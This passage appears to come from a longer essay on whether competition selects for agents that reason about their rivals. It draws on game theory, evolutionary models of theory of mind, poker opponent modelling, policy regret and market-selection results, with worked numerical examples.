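Foster and Young reached a similar conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), for players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Their argument is easiest to see in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A rational player will choose at random only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If each payoff includes a tiny random bonus, a tie has probability zero, so each player has one best choice and makes it with certainty. An opponent who could predict that choice would win. But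 both players can't win the same round, so at least one must be predicting badly or failing to choose the best move.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it to find out whether some program will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*. That second program can also query the oracle, so a program could check which of 1 or 0 it is more likely to output itself, and then output the other. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly *p*. In this example it gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is wrong.

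An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, α and β, whose values lie between 0 and 1. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of α − value of β + 1) / 2

and asks whether this probability is above one half. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent chooses α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and so the agent randomises too.

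An agent that reasons in this way is itself a program with access to the oracle, so its list of possible opponents includes itself as well as every ordinary program. No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one with increasing accuracy. The program cannot determine how accurate its approximation is at any point.

Agents that don't know what game they are playing can still get stuck with a poor strategy. Suppose one player in matching pennies always repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the time, and the second could do much better by predicting the pattern. But if the second player starts out convinced that any change will bring zero reward forever, it will never try one. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis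 at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then picks again. These agents explore enough to approach an equilibrium in any game that a computer can simulate.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting that the 2016 paper lacked. It also explains why the impossibility results don't apply. Nachbar's theorem requires that whenever the set of possible strategies contains a randomising one, it also contains a predictable one that makes only moves the randomising strategy is reasonably likely to make. The set of programs with a reflective oracle doesn't meet this condition. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can vary by any real number, but here a program must be able to calculate the payoffs.

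The most doubtful assumption is that all the players use the same oracle, which breaks their ties consistently. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be reasonable for those who share a culture.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent treats its own behaviour as evidence about others who resemble it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice. A world of similar agents also has a shorter description than a world of unrelated ones, so the theory gives it a higher prior probability. For Harris's claim, this implies that a population descended from one ancestor, or many copies of one AI model, may add much less complexity than its size suggests.

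These theorems show that unlimited reasoners could hold consistent beliefs about one another, but not that selection would produce anything similar. In matching pennies, the theory predicts that players who care mainly about the next round eventually choose heads or tails at random, which they could have done from the start by tossing a coin.

### When rivals add little

Some games have simple equilibria that players soon find. Children who play noughts and crosses learn to force a draw, and after that their opponents no longer surprise them.

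A large number of rivals can also be easier to predict than a few. Suppose each driver in a city independently crosses a bridge with probability one half. With four drivers, the number on the bridge typically differs from the average of two by about one, or 50%. With 10,000 drivers, it typically differs from the average of 5,000 by about 50, or 1%. A driver can then treat the traffic as part of the environment, without modeling any other driver.

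This works only if the drivers decide independently. If they all avoid the bridge because it was crowded yesterday, it will be empty today and crowded again tomorrow. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes populations of learners who share common resources and adjust their behaviour in steps that never shrink. Their behaviour can become chaotic, and unlike the players in Sato's simulations, they do worse on average than they would at equilibrium. Having many rivals therefore simplifies the world only when their reactions cancel out.

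Rivals can also be so random that there is nothing to learn, like a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with equal probability. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022), people played against different kinds of computer opponents. They learned to exploit an opponent's weakness, even if this meant giving up a move that had just won, but they played almost at random when the opponent had no weakness.

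### Complexity that an agent can use

Reasoning about a rival, like reasoning about any other source of variety, helps only if the agent's observations give some clue to the best action. Suppose a rival in rock-paper-scissors plays the move that beats the agent's previous move 60% of the time, and each of the other two moves 20% of the time. If the rival plays all three moves equally often overall, an agent that only counts them will find no pattern. An agent that notices how the rival responds to its previous move can win 60% of rounds and lose 20%, an average gain of 0.4 per round if a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1.

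The habit must also last long enough for the agent to exploit it. If the agent needs 30 rounds to discover the habit and the rival keeps it for 1,000, the agent gains about 388 points in the remaining 970 rounds. If the rival changes its habit every 20 rounds, each habit is gone before the agent discovers it. A faster learner, or one that could predict the changes, might still gain points.

An ideal reasoner could exploit one regular habit in a rival whose other behaviour it couldn't predict at all. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves an analogous result for a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before, while the others follow no rule that a computer could calculate. Standard Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short descriptions, can fail to learn this pattern,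 but a version with a reflective oracle learns it. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that uses the rule where it applies and copies the predictor everywhere else. Because the predictor already gives this hypothesis some weight, it can't do much worse than the hypothesis over the whole sequence.

In interactive competition, however, such habits tend to disappear. When one candidate exploits a rival's habit, the rival's score falls, and selection favours rivals without it. If the survivors play randomly, reasoning about them no longer helps. Competition can keep rewarding reasoning only if new habits keep appearing and each lasts long enough for an agent to discover and exploit it.

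## Does an agent need a model of its rivals to compete well?

An agent has nothing to model if its rivals have no usable habits, but it may not need a model even if they have many. In some games, a fixed strategy guarantees a respectable result against any opponent. Whether selection favours that strategy over one that models its rivals depends on the other players and the scoring.

### A strategy that ignores the opponent

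Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock, paper and scissors with frequencies r, p and s. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, rock earns an average of s − p per round, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. A player who picks each move a third of the time therefore earns

⅓ × [(s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r)] = 0,

whatever the frequencies are. This holds even if the opponent knows exactly how the player chooses. The opponent can secure zero in the same way, so no strategy can guarantee more.

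Equal frequencies work here only because the game is symmetrical. Suppose a striker always scores a penalty if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. If the keeper guesses correctly, a shot to the left still goes in 60% of the time and a shot to the right 40% of the time. A striker who shoots left with probability *x* scores with probability 1 − 0.4*x* if the keeper dives left, and 0.4 + 0.6*x* if the keeper dives right. The two are equal when *x* is 0.6, so a striker who shoots left 60% of the time scores 76% of the time against any keeper. A keeper who dives left 60% of the time holds any striker to 76%.

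In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a balance of this kind. This result is called the minimax theorem, and the average that each side can guarantee is called the value of the game. To find a strategy that guarantees this value, a player needs to know the rules and payoffs but nothing about the opponent.

Playing at random is safe, but it gives up the 0.25 points a round that paper gained against the earlier opponent, who played rock half the time. A player who always chooses paper, however, loses a whole point whenever the opponent switches to scissors. If that happens in more than one round in five, always choosing paper loses more than it gains. The opponent may even have played too much rock on purpose to set this up.

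Whether an agent should model its rivals therefore depends on which rivals it faces. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) describes programming contests in rock-paper-scissors. A program that played at random finished with only an average score, because stronger programs took points from weaker ones. The champion in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' play and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same to it. Selecting for total winnings in such a contest would favour modelling, whereas selecting for programs that no opponent can beat on average would favour the random one.

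### Poker with and without an opponent model

In 2017 the poker program Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, used the safe approach to beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It played an approximate equilibrium strategy, so it reacted to its opponents' bets but not to their personal weaknesses. Between sessions it filled gaps in its own strategy that their bets had exposed.

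Programs of this type find their strategies by playing against themselves a huge number of times and shifting towards the actions that would have done better. They need rivals during training, even though they can do without an opponent model afterwards.

An equilibrium strategy can win money at poker without predicting its opponents' mistakes, because some bets lose money against it and people make them. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play at random. It only breaks even, because every move earns zero against it on average.

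A program that did predict its opponents could win more. Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, tested several ways of modelling an opponent with a fixed strategy in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. They worked out the best reply to each model and measured how far it fell short of the best reply to the real opponent. On their scale, 0 is a perfect reply and 1 is no better than a reply that assumes the opponent acts at random.

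One method describes the opponent as a mixture of strategies from a library. When some mixture fitted the opponent, this method scored below 0.01 within 110 hands (lower is better). When no mixture fitted, a method that reconstructs the opponent's strategy without a library averaged 0.49. The worst methods in that case averaged between 1.6 and 3.9, so a bad opponent model was considerably worse than assuming random play.

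The minimax guarantee also does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. With three players, two may happen to act in ways that ruin the third, even if the third plays an equilibrium strategy. Coordination games may have several equilibria, and a player who picks one gets nothing if the partner picks another.

### Being right without being smart

Selection may not favour modelling rivals for long, even where it helps at first. In *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991), a large population repeatedly plays the same two-player game. "Dumb" players always make the one move they inherit. "Smart" players know the rules and the proportions of less smart players, and they avoid any move that could not be a best reply. A level-1 smart player accounts for the dumb players' behaviour, a level-2 player also anticipates the level-1 players, and so on. If several moves remain, an inherited preference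 decides between them. Types that earn more than the average become more common.

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Every smart player works this out and defects. Dumb players who always cooperate die out, but those who always defect get the same payoff as the smart players. As Stahl puts it, "being right is just as good as being smart". Once everyone defects, all the remaining types grow at the same rate, so their shares of the population stop changing.

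Dumb players also survive in any game where the population's overall behaviour settles down, because some players at every level of reasoning then make a move that does as well as any other. If behaviour never settles, dumb players still can't vanish for good as long as there is a limit to how smart players can be. Such a limit would exist if each higher level of reasoning took more resources. Dekel and Scotchmer, in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, similarly found that players who inherit the rule of replying optimally to the last generation need not displace players who inherit a fixed strategy.

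One objection is that real populations play many different games. Stahl replies that a dumb player could inherit a separate response to each one. With ten games and three moves in each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible lists of responses, and a player who inherits the right list again does as well as any reasoner. This is plausible for ten games, but as with the robot's table of routes, adding more games soon makes the number of lists too large for any population to contain the right one.

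### When reasoners meet each other

In Stahl's model, smart players never do worse than lucky ones. *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) shows that they can, even without a penalty for reasoning. In Mohlin's model, type 0 players choose at random, and type 1 players make the best reply to random play. Each higher type makes the best reply to the actual mix of types below it, but overlooks players who reason at least as deeply as it does. In experiments with unfamiliar games, most people behave like type 1 or 2.

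Consider a game with three moves and the following payoffs:

| Player's move | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Against a random opponent, B earns 8/3 on average, more than A or C, so type 1 plays B. But two type 1 players earn nothing when they meet, while a random player who meets one of them earns 5/3. Each group therefore earns more than the other when it is rare. Mohlin finds that the population settles at 15/19 random players, or about 79%, where both groups earn about 2.1 per game.

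Deeper reasoning does win in games that Mohlin calls "Machiavellian", where the best counter to any strategy is a somewhat more cunning one. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two travellers each claim between 0 and 200 for a lost item. The airline pays both the lower claim, plus a bonus of 2 for whoever made it and minus a penalty of 2 for the other. Type 1 claims 196, which is a best reply to a random claim. Type 2 claims 195 if most of the others are type 1. Selection eventually removes every type that takes too few of these undercutting steps to reach the equilibrium, in which both travellers claim the minimum.

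This changes if players can identify less sophisticated opponents, and if two players of the same type recognise each other and play the equilibrium. When type 2 meets type 1, type 2 claims 195 and receives 197, while type 1 claims 196 and receives 193. When two type 2 players meet, they both claim the minimum and get almost nothing. A single type 1 player in a population of type 2s therefore earns far more than the type 2s do, because its predictably high claim gives them a reason to claim a large amount too. In a smaller version with three reasoning types, the population settled at about 24% type 1, 13% type 2 and 64% type 3.

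Whether simple players survive thus depends heavily on the game and on what players can see. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), reports that lower types also coexist with higher ones in a model where players respond to the average of past play.

In the centipede game, two players alternate between turns, and on each turn a player can take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Reasoning backward from the end of the game implies that the first player should take it immediately. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) reports that limited reasoning evolves in this game if players sometimes make reasoning errors and larger gains lie ahead. An optimistic bias evolves too, and the resulting play is close to the average behaviour of people in experiments.

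### New menus and familiar tastes

Inherited strategies are most likely to work when a population plays the same game over and over. Tit-for-tat, for example, can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* that it is an inflexible rule without any theory of mind. Qi and Vul argue in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* that the games theorists usually study are too simple to require theory of mind, and that the need for it arises in games that vary.

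Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose Ann picks one of two restaurants, and Bob then picks the dish they will share. The first restaurant serves Ann's favourite and least favourite dishes, and the second serves her second and third choices. She should choose the first if Bob prefers her favourite dish to her least favourite, and the second otherwise. If she knows only her own tastes, whichever restaurant she picks will be wrong for half of the preferences Bob might have. But if she has seen Bob choose between her favourite and least favourite dishes before, she can choose correctly even when this combination of menus is new to her.

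There are far fewer tastes to learn than menus. A hundred dishes form 4,950 pairs, but they can fill the four places on the two menus in 100⁴, or 100 million, ways. In the model, a new dish appears at the start of each period, and with *m* dishes available people play about m^α rounds before the next one arrives, so new dishes arrive more often when α is low. If α is 2 and the population starts with one dish, it will have played about 338,000 rounds by the end of the period with 100 dishes. That is plenty to observe Bob's choice between most pairs, but it covers less than 0.4% of the possible menus.

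"Naive" players in the model apply a fixed rule, based only on their own payoffs, whenever they face a new combination. When they meet that combination again, there is no limit on how cleverly they can play. "Sophisticated" players learn each rival's preferences one pair of outcomes at a time. Both types always take an option that is certain to be better for them, so the last player's choices reveal that player's preferences. Sophisticated players can then use those preferences to interpret the second-to-last player's choices, and so on back through the game.

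The theorem states that if each player has A options at every turn, the sophisticated players who always make the best choice given their rivals' preferences take over almost the whole population when

1 < α < A² − 1.

The proof is a counting argument. The number of rounds grows roughly as m^(α+1). The number of pairs grows as m², so sophisticated players can learn almost everything if α is above 1. The number of combinations that the second-to-last player can face grows as m^(A²), so naive players keep meeting new ones if α is below A² − 1. In the restaurant example A is 2, so the upper limit on α is 3. For a player one move further from the end, who has eight dishes to consider instead of four, the upper limit is 7 and the lower limit is still 1.

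Below the lower limit, too much is new for any player to cope. Above the upper limit, naive players have seen most combinations before and may do just as well as sophisticated ones. Between the two, sophisticated players win even if their sophistication slightly lowers their payoff in every game. This result answers Stahl's point about lucky players. With hindsight, one could write down a naive rule that would have been right every time, but a finite set of rules fixed in advance will almost certainly not include it.

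This is the clearest case for modelling rivals, and the sophisticated players show a narrow form of general reasoning, since they work out good choices in games made unfamiliar by new outcomes. Robalino and Robson leave open how the players do this internally. A list of pairwise preferences and a mechanical procedure for using it would be enough. The model also makes rivals unusually easy to learn about, because their preferences never change and nobody gains by hiding what they want when players are constantly matched with new partners from a large population.

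### How deep should a model go?

An agent that models its rivals has to decide how much reasoning to attribute to them. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated agents that differ in their order of theory of mind, the number of levels of "I think that you think". In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent has mostly played paper, an agent of order zero expects more paper and plays scissors. An agent of order one that has mostly played paper itself expects the opponent to play scissors, so it plays rock. If the opponent has mostly played paper, an agent of order two reasons that the opponent expects scissors and will play rock, so it plays paper. Agents above order zero also track how well each prediction has worked, which lets them fall back on simpler reasoning against a simpler opponent.

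De Weerd and colleagues used four zero-sum games. Two were versions of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, one of which they included in case three moves left too little room for deep reasoning. In the fourth, each player has tokens numbered one to five and plays each token once, with the higher token winning the round. Perfectly rational players who know this about each other would choose at random in all four games. But the researchers found that simulated agents of order one and order two clearly beat opponents of lower order, while going on to order three added much less.

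Researchers built the agents in these contests, so the results measure how much each extra level helps but don't show that selection would produce those levels. The benefit also depends on opponents not playing at random.

More depth can even harm coordination. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, gave pairs of language-model agents a game in which they scored points only by choosing different options. When each agent could see only its partner's last choice, pairs whose theory-of-mind orders differed by one scored the maximum of 75 points. All other pairs scored 0, including pairs of second-order agents. Agents that reason alike tend to make the same choice, so Mu and colleagues built an agent that estimates its partner's order from experience and adjusts to it.

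### A goalkeeper of unknown type

Nayebi's theorem on memory gives a lower limit on what an agent must know about its rivals if we treat a rival's fixed strategy as a hidden part of the environment. Nayebi does not apply the theorem to rivals.

Suppose a goalkeeper saves every shot they dive towards and none of the others. Half of all keepers dive left 80% of the time, and the other half dive left 20% of the time. A shot to the right therefore scores with probability 0.8 against the first type and 0.2 against the second, and these probabilities are reversed for a shot to the left. The two types can be told apart only by their past dives.

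A striker who doesn't remember those dives is in the same position as the robot that forgets which way it turned into the corridor. Such a striker scores half the time on average, when the best possible rate is 80%, so the average regret is

1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375.

This equals the theorem's lower limit for these odds. If the difference between types mattered in only a fifth of the striker's decisions, the limit would be a fifth as large, or 0.075.

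Any agent with lower regret must hold some information that distinguishes the two types. This is a minimal opponent model, and the agent doesn't need theory of mind to have it. A striker who remembers five dives and assumes the keeper favours the more common side will be correct about 94% of the time, which reduces the regret to about 0.04.

The striker who ignores the keeper and picks a side at random is also playing the equilibrium strategy of this game, which has a value of 0.5. This policy has the best worst-case guarantee but still has a regret of 0.375 against the opponents it meets. Both results can hold because the minimax theorem is about the worst opponent, while Nayebi's theorem is about an average over a given set of opponents. If selection rewards average success against rivals with stable and different weaknesses, it favours agents that can tell those rivals apart.

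### Rivals who respond

The calculation holds only if the keeper doesn't learn. If the keeper adapts to the striker's shots, the striker no longer has a fixed 80% chance. The best achievable result then depends on how the keeper would have reacted to a different policy, so 80% is no longer the right standard for calculating regret.

Theorists of learning have a measure for this situation, called policy regret. Ordinary regret in repeated games compares an agent's total with what the best fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had made exactly the same moves. Policy regret also takes into account how the opponent would have responded to that policy. As Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, defines it, the policy regret over T episodes is

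max over π* of Σ [value of π* against the response to π* − value of the policy used against the actual response],

where the sum runs over the episodes.

Ordinary regret and policy regret can differ greatly. Suppose an agent always defects in 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs used earlier. It earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Always cooperating would have earned it only 3 against the same sequence of moves, so it has no ordinary regret. But if the agent had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 300. Its policy regret is therefore at least 196.

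No agent can guarantee low policy regret against every responsive rival. Suppose a rival with unlimited memory uses the agent's first move to decide whether to cooperate forever, and the agent can't know which move will win its cooperation. A wrong first move lowers the agent's payoff in every later round, so the average loss never shrinks. If the rival remembers only a limited number of episodes, the agent can recover by keeping to one policy long enough to see the response, then trying another.

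Arora proves that an algorithm based on this idea can make the average loss shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The proof assumes that the rival's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy and that the agent's observations are informative enough. The algorithm separately estimates how the world works and how the rival responds to different policies.

This algorithm does well with an opponent model, but other agents can do well without one. An agent that always cooperates has almost no policy regret against tit-for-tat, and it needs no information about its partner. As with world models, an opponent model could be necessary only if the agent had to succeed against many rivals whose responses called for different policies. Even then, Nayebi's theorem could not prove that the model is necessary, because it assumes fixed probabilities.

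## Do markets select for traders who reason well?

Harris's conjecture grew out of an example about option prices. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a certain date. Suppose the right to buy at $100 costs $4.00 and the right to buy at $101 costs $3.70. A trader who buys the $100 option and sells the $101 option pays 30 cents overall. This pair pays out $1 if the share ends at $101 or more, and nothing if it ends at $100 or less. The price is fair if the share has about a 30% chance of ending at $101 or more. Repeating this with other options gives a probability for each range of share prices, even if no trader has stated one. These probabilities are approximate, because option prices also include payment for bearing risk. Wentworth used the example to show how an observer can infer beliefs from trade-offs.

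If the true chance is 40%, anyone who buys the pair for 30 cents gains 10 cents on average, so traders have an immediate reason to correct the price. Harris's other reason for trusting such prices was that traders had already been selected for high returns. Surviving that selection doesn't show that they reason well, and since at least 1950 economists have studied what this kind of selection favours.

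### Petrol on only one road

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive if they make a profit, whether through reasoning or luck. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no traveller changes roads.

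Long survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Judging whether a century-old firm owes its age to good decisions would require knowing how many firms started out and what risks they took.

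In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists may assume firms maximise profits, because firms that happen to behave like well-informed profit maximisers prosper and expand, while others shrink. Paul Cootner applied similar reasoning to investors in 1964. He argued that better forecasters would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more influence and bring prices closer to the truth. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces this history and calls the general idea the market selection hypothesis.

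### Two traders and a biased coin

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved a version of the hypothesis for complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible event. If the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, only traders' beliefs and patience determine who survives in the long run. Among equally patient traders, wealth flows to those whose beliefs are closest to the truth.

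For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One trader believes the chance of heads is 60% and another believes it is 50%. Each starts with $100 and bets all their money every round, split between heads and tails in proportion to their belief. The winning bets share the whole pot.

In the first round, the accurate trader bets $60 on heads and the other bets $50. If the coin lands heads, these bets share $200, so the accurate trader gets about $109 and the other gets $91. The accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's has risen by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If the coin lands tails, it falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

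0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per round. If 180 of 300 rounds are heads, the accurate trader ends up about 420 times as rich as the other. Luck still matters for a long time. The trader who believes 0.5 has about a 29% chance of being ahead after 30 rounds and about a 4% chance after 300.

The price of a bet that pays $1 on heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 0.55 and ends very close to 0.6. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares change exactly as a statistician's probabilities for competing hypotheses would. A statistician who initially gave equal weight to 0.6 and 0.5 would also favour 0.6 by 420 to 1 after those 300 rounds. The market price therefore responds to the evidence as the statistician's forecast would, even though neither trader's beliefs change.

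Rivals don't make this market any harder. Other traders' bets affect everyone's payouts, but not the ratio between any two traders' wealth. A trader who wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible relative to the others' should bet 60% on heads whatever the others believe, so modeling them wouldn't help.

If no trader is right, the market selects the one who is least wrong. Suppose one trader puts the probability of an event at 0.5 and another at 0.75, and the true probability lies between them but nearer 0.5. The first trader eventually holds almost all the wealth, so the price settles at 0.5. If wealth had stayed equally divided, the price would have been 0.625, which is closer to the truth than either belief. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite errors.

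### Accurate traders who lose

Patience can outweigh accuracy. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q),

where β measures patience, *p* is the true probability of each outcome and *q* is the trader's belief. The sum is zero for a trader with correct beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses almost everything.

In the coin market, β is also the share of wealth that a trader saves and bets each round. Suppose the accurate trader saves 95% and the trader who believes the probability of heads is 0.5 saves 98%. Their indices are about −0.051 and −0.040, so the trader with the wrong belief wins. After 300 rounds with 180 heads, that trader is about 27 times as rich as the accurate one.

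The result can also fail in incomplete markets, where traders can't make every bet they would like to. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders buy an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, while the other expects it to triple. The optimist saves more to buy more of it, and the realist has no way to bet against the optimist's forecast. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the realist holds less than 2% of their combined wealth. If traders could bet directly on the asset's return, the optimist would lose.

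Noise traders, who act on mistaken or irrelevant information, are a more contested exception. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders who misjudge how risky their investments are and take excessive risks. In the model, these risks can earn them higher average returns than rational investors get, and they are very likely to end up with a large share of total wealth.

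But higher average returns don't guarantee survival. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to multiply a person's wealth by 1.6 or by 0.5. The average gain is 5% per round, but one win and one loss leave the gambler with 80% of the original money. Over many rounds, almost everyone who keeps staking everything is ruined, while a few lucky gamblers become rich enough to keep the average rising. De Long and colleagues use a similar effect to argue that noise traders can thrive as a group even though a typical noise trader does badly.

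Blume and Easley object that this works only with an unlimited supply of noise traders. With any fixed number of them, even the luckiest eventually fall behind. The 1991 model also assumes that noise traders don't affect prices. If they came to own most of the market, their mistakes would move prices, and better-informed traders might profit. Blume and Easley consider incomplete markets a simpler explanation of how noise traders could survive.

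### Traders who bid at random

A market can also look rational without any selection among its traders. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes a classroom market from 1989 with six buyers and six sellers, most of them business students. Each seller knew only their own costs, and each buyer knew only what the goods were worth to them. Economic theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and prices quickly settled close to that range.

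The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked Sunder to write one too. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line strategy. Sellers asked for a random price between the item's cost and $200, and buyers offered a random price between zero and the item's value to them. The program had no memory and didn't learn, yet twelve copies of it achieved around 99% of the possible gains from trade, about the same as the students. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993), they concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction.

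Suppose an item is worth $150 to one buyer and $90 to another. If each bids a random amount up to that value, the first buyer outbids the second 70% of the time. When the wrong buyer wins, $60 of the possible gain is lost. If the item is worth only $30 to the second buyer, a mistake loses $120 but happens only 10% of the time. Because the highest bid wins, the worst mistakes are rare, even though no buyer is trying to avoid them. Several rounds of bidding also help, because buyers and sellers who fail to agree can try again.

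Later researchers found that random traders didn't achieve efficient outcomes without the limit that stops buyers from bidding more than an item is worth to them. Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that a market can't impose this limit, because only the buyers know what the item is worth to them. The limit is therefore a form of rational behaviour built into the traders. Sunder accepts that the traders must avoid losses, but considers this a very weak kind of rationality.

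Gjerstad and Shachat also show that prices never fully settled with random traders. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 with people. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten found that even the average price could be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand were asymmetrical.

Another condition is one of the auction's rules. Gode and Sunder cancelled all outstanding bids and offers after each sale, so the remaining traders had to choose new random prices. *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2008) simulated markets of 200 random traders with and without this rule. The traders achieved 91% of the possible gains with it, but about 50% when old bids remained and each trader chose a price just once.

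These criticisms weaken the claim that market rules can replace intelligence, but random traders still did remarkably well under suitable rules. An efficient market is therefore poor evidence that its traders reason, though an individual trader might still gain by reasoning. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to find strategies that did better in a market of simple traders like these. Selection for profit could therefore favour skilled traders even where the market would be almost as efficient without them.

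### When the ability to learn pays

In the coin market, selection acts on beliefs, and it makes no difference whether a trader worked out the figure of 0.6, inherited it or guessed it. Suppose a third trader starts with no opinion and learns from the results. After each round, this learner bets a share of

(heads so far + 1) / (rounds so far + 2)

on heads. After three heads in four rounds, for example, the share is 4/6. If 180 of the first 300 rounds are heads, the learner ends up about 30 times as rich as the trader who always believes 0.5, but the trader who believed 0.6 from the start is about 14 times as rich as the learner. The learner made poor bets while finding out what the other trader already believed, and never makes up for them.

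Blume and Easley prove that in these conditions, among equally patient traders who all eventually learn the truth, those who have to estimate more parameters lose out to those who estimate fewer. A stable market can therefore select against the ability to consider more possibilities, much as stable environments selected against learning in fruit flies.

Changing conditions can reverse this. Suppose the chance of heads falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after 300 rounds, and the coin lands heads 120 times in the next 300. Over all 600 rounds, the best fixed belief is 0.5. A learner who notices the change immediately and starts again ends up nearly 900 times as rich as a trader who always believes 0.5. But a learner who assumes the chance never changes and keeps averaging over all the rounds ends up with a twentieth of that trader's wealth. Traders in this market profit partly by recognising that old evidence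 no longer applies.

A market of traders with fixed beliefs can also adapt, as the traffic from Chicago did, but it may adapt very slowly. If one trader always believes the chance is 0.6 and another always believes it is 0.4, the first is about 37 billion times as rich after 300 rounds in which the chance is 0.6. When the chance then falls to 0.4, the price stays close to 0.6 for more than 250 rounds, and anyone who notices the change can profit in the meantime.

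Changes can also come too fast for learning to help, so novelty favours sophistication only within limits, as it does in unfamiliar games. If the chance switches every 20 rounds, then over a typical 20 rounds a learner who starts again after each switch falls to about 40% of the wealth of the trader who believes the chance is 0.5. This happens because the chance switches again before the learner has regained the wealth lost while learning.

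Traders do not affect how the coin changes, but next month's share price depends partly on what other traders do. Rivals could therefore create the changes that make learning worthwhile, as Harris's conjecture requires, if their habits last long enough to be learned.

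## Do agents evolved or trained against rivals become more general?

To find out whether competition makes computer programs more general, researchers can evolve or train one group against rivals that adapt and another on a task that stays the same, then test both on opponents or problems that neither has met. They can't make this comparison with a stock market, because nobody can rerun one with the same traders but without the competition.

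If the group with rivals does better, the reason may not be rivalry itself. Suppose a tennis player practises with a friend who is improving at the same rate. The friend notices the player's weak backhand and aims at it, but also plays at about the right level and hits the ball to many different places. A machine that served faster as the player improved and aimed at random would also provide matched difficulty and variety, but it wouldn't target the backhand. To separate the effect of a responsive opponent from the effects of difficulty and variety, an experiment has to compare rivals with a control like this machine.

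### Test cases that evolve

An early experiment used sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are the wrong way round. Computer scientists look for the shortest list that works. For 16 numbers, the shortest known network had 65 steps in 1962 and 60 by 1969, although the discoverers of the 65-step network had conjectured that none could be shorter.

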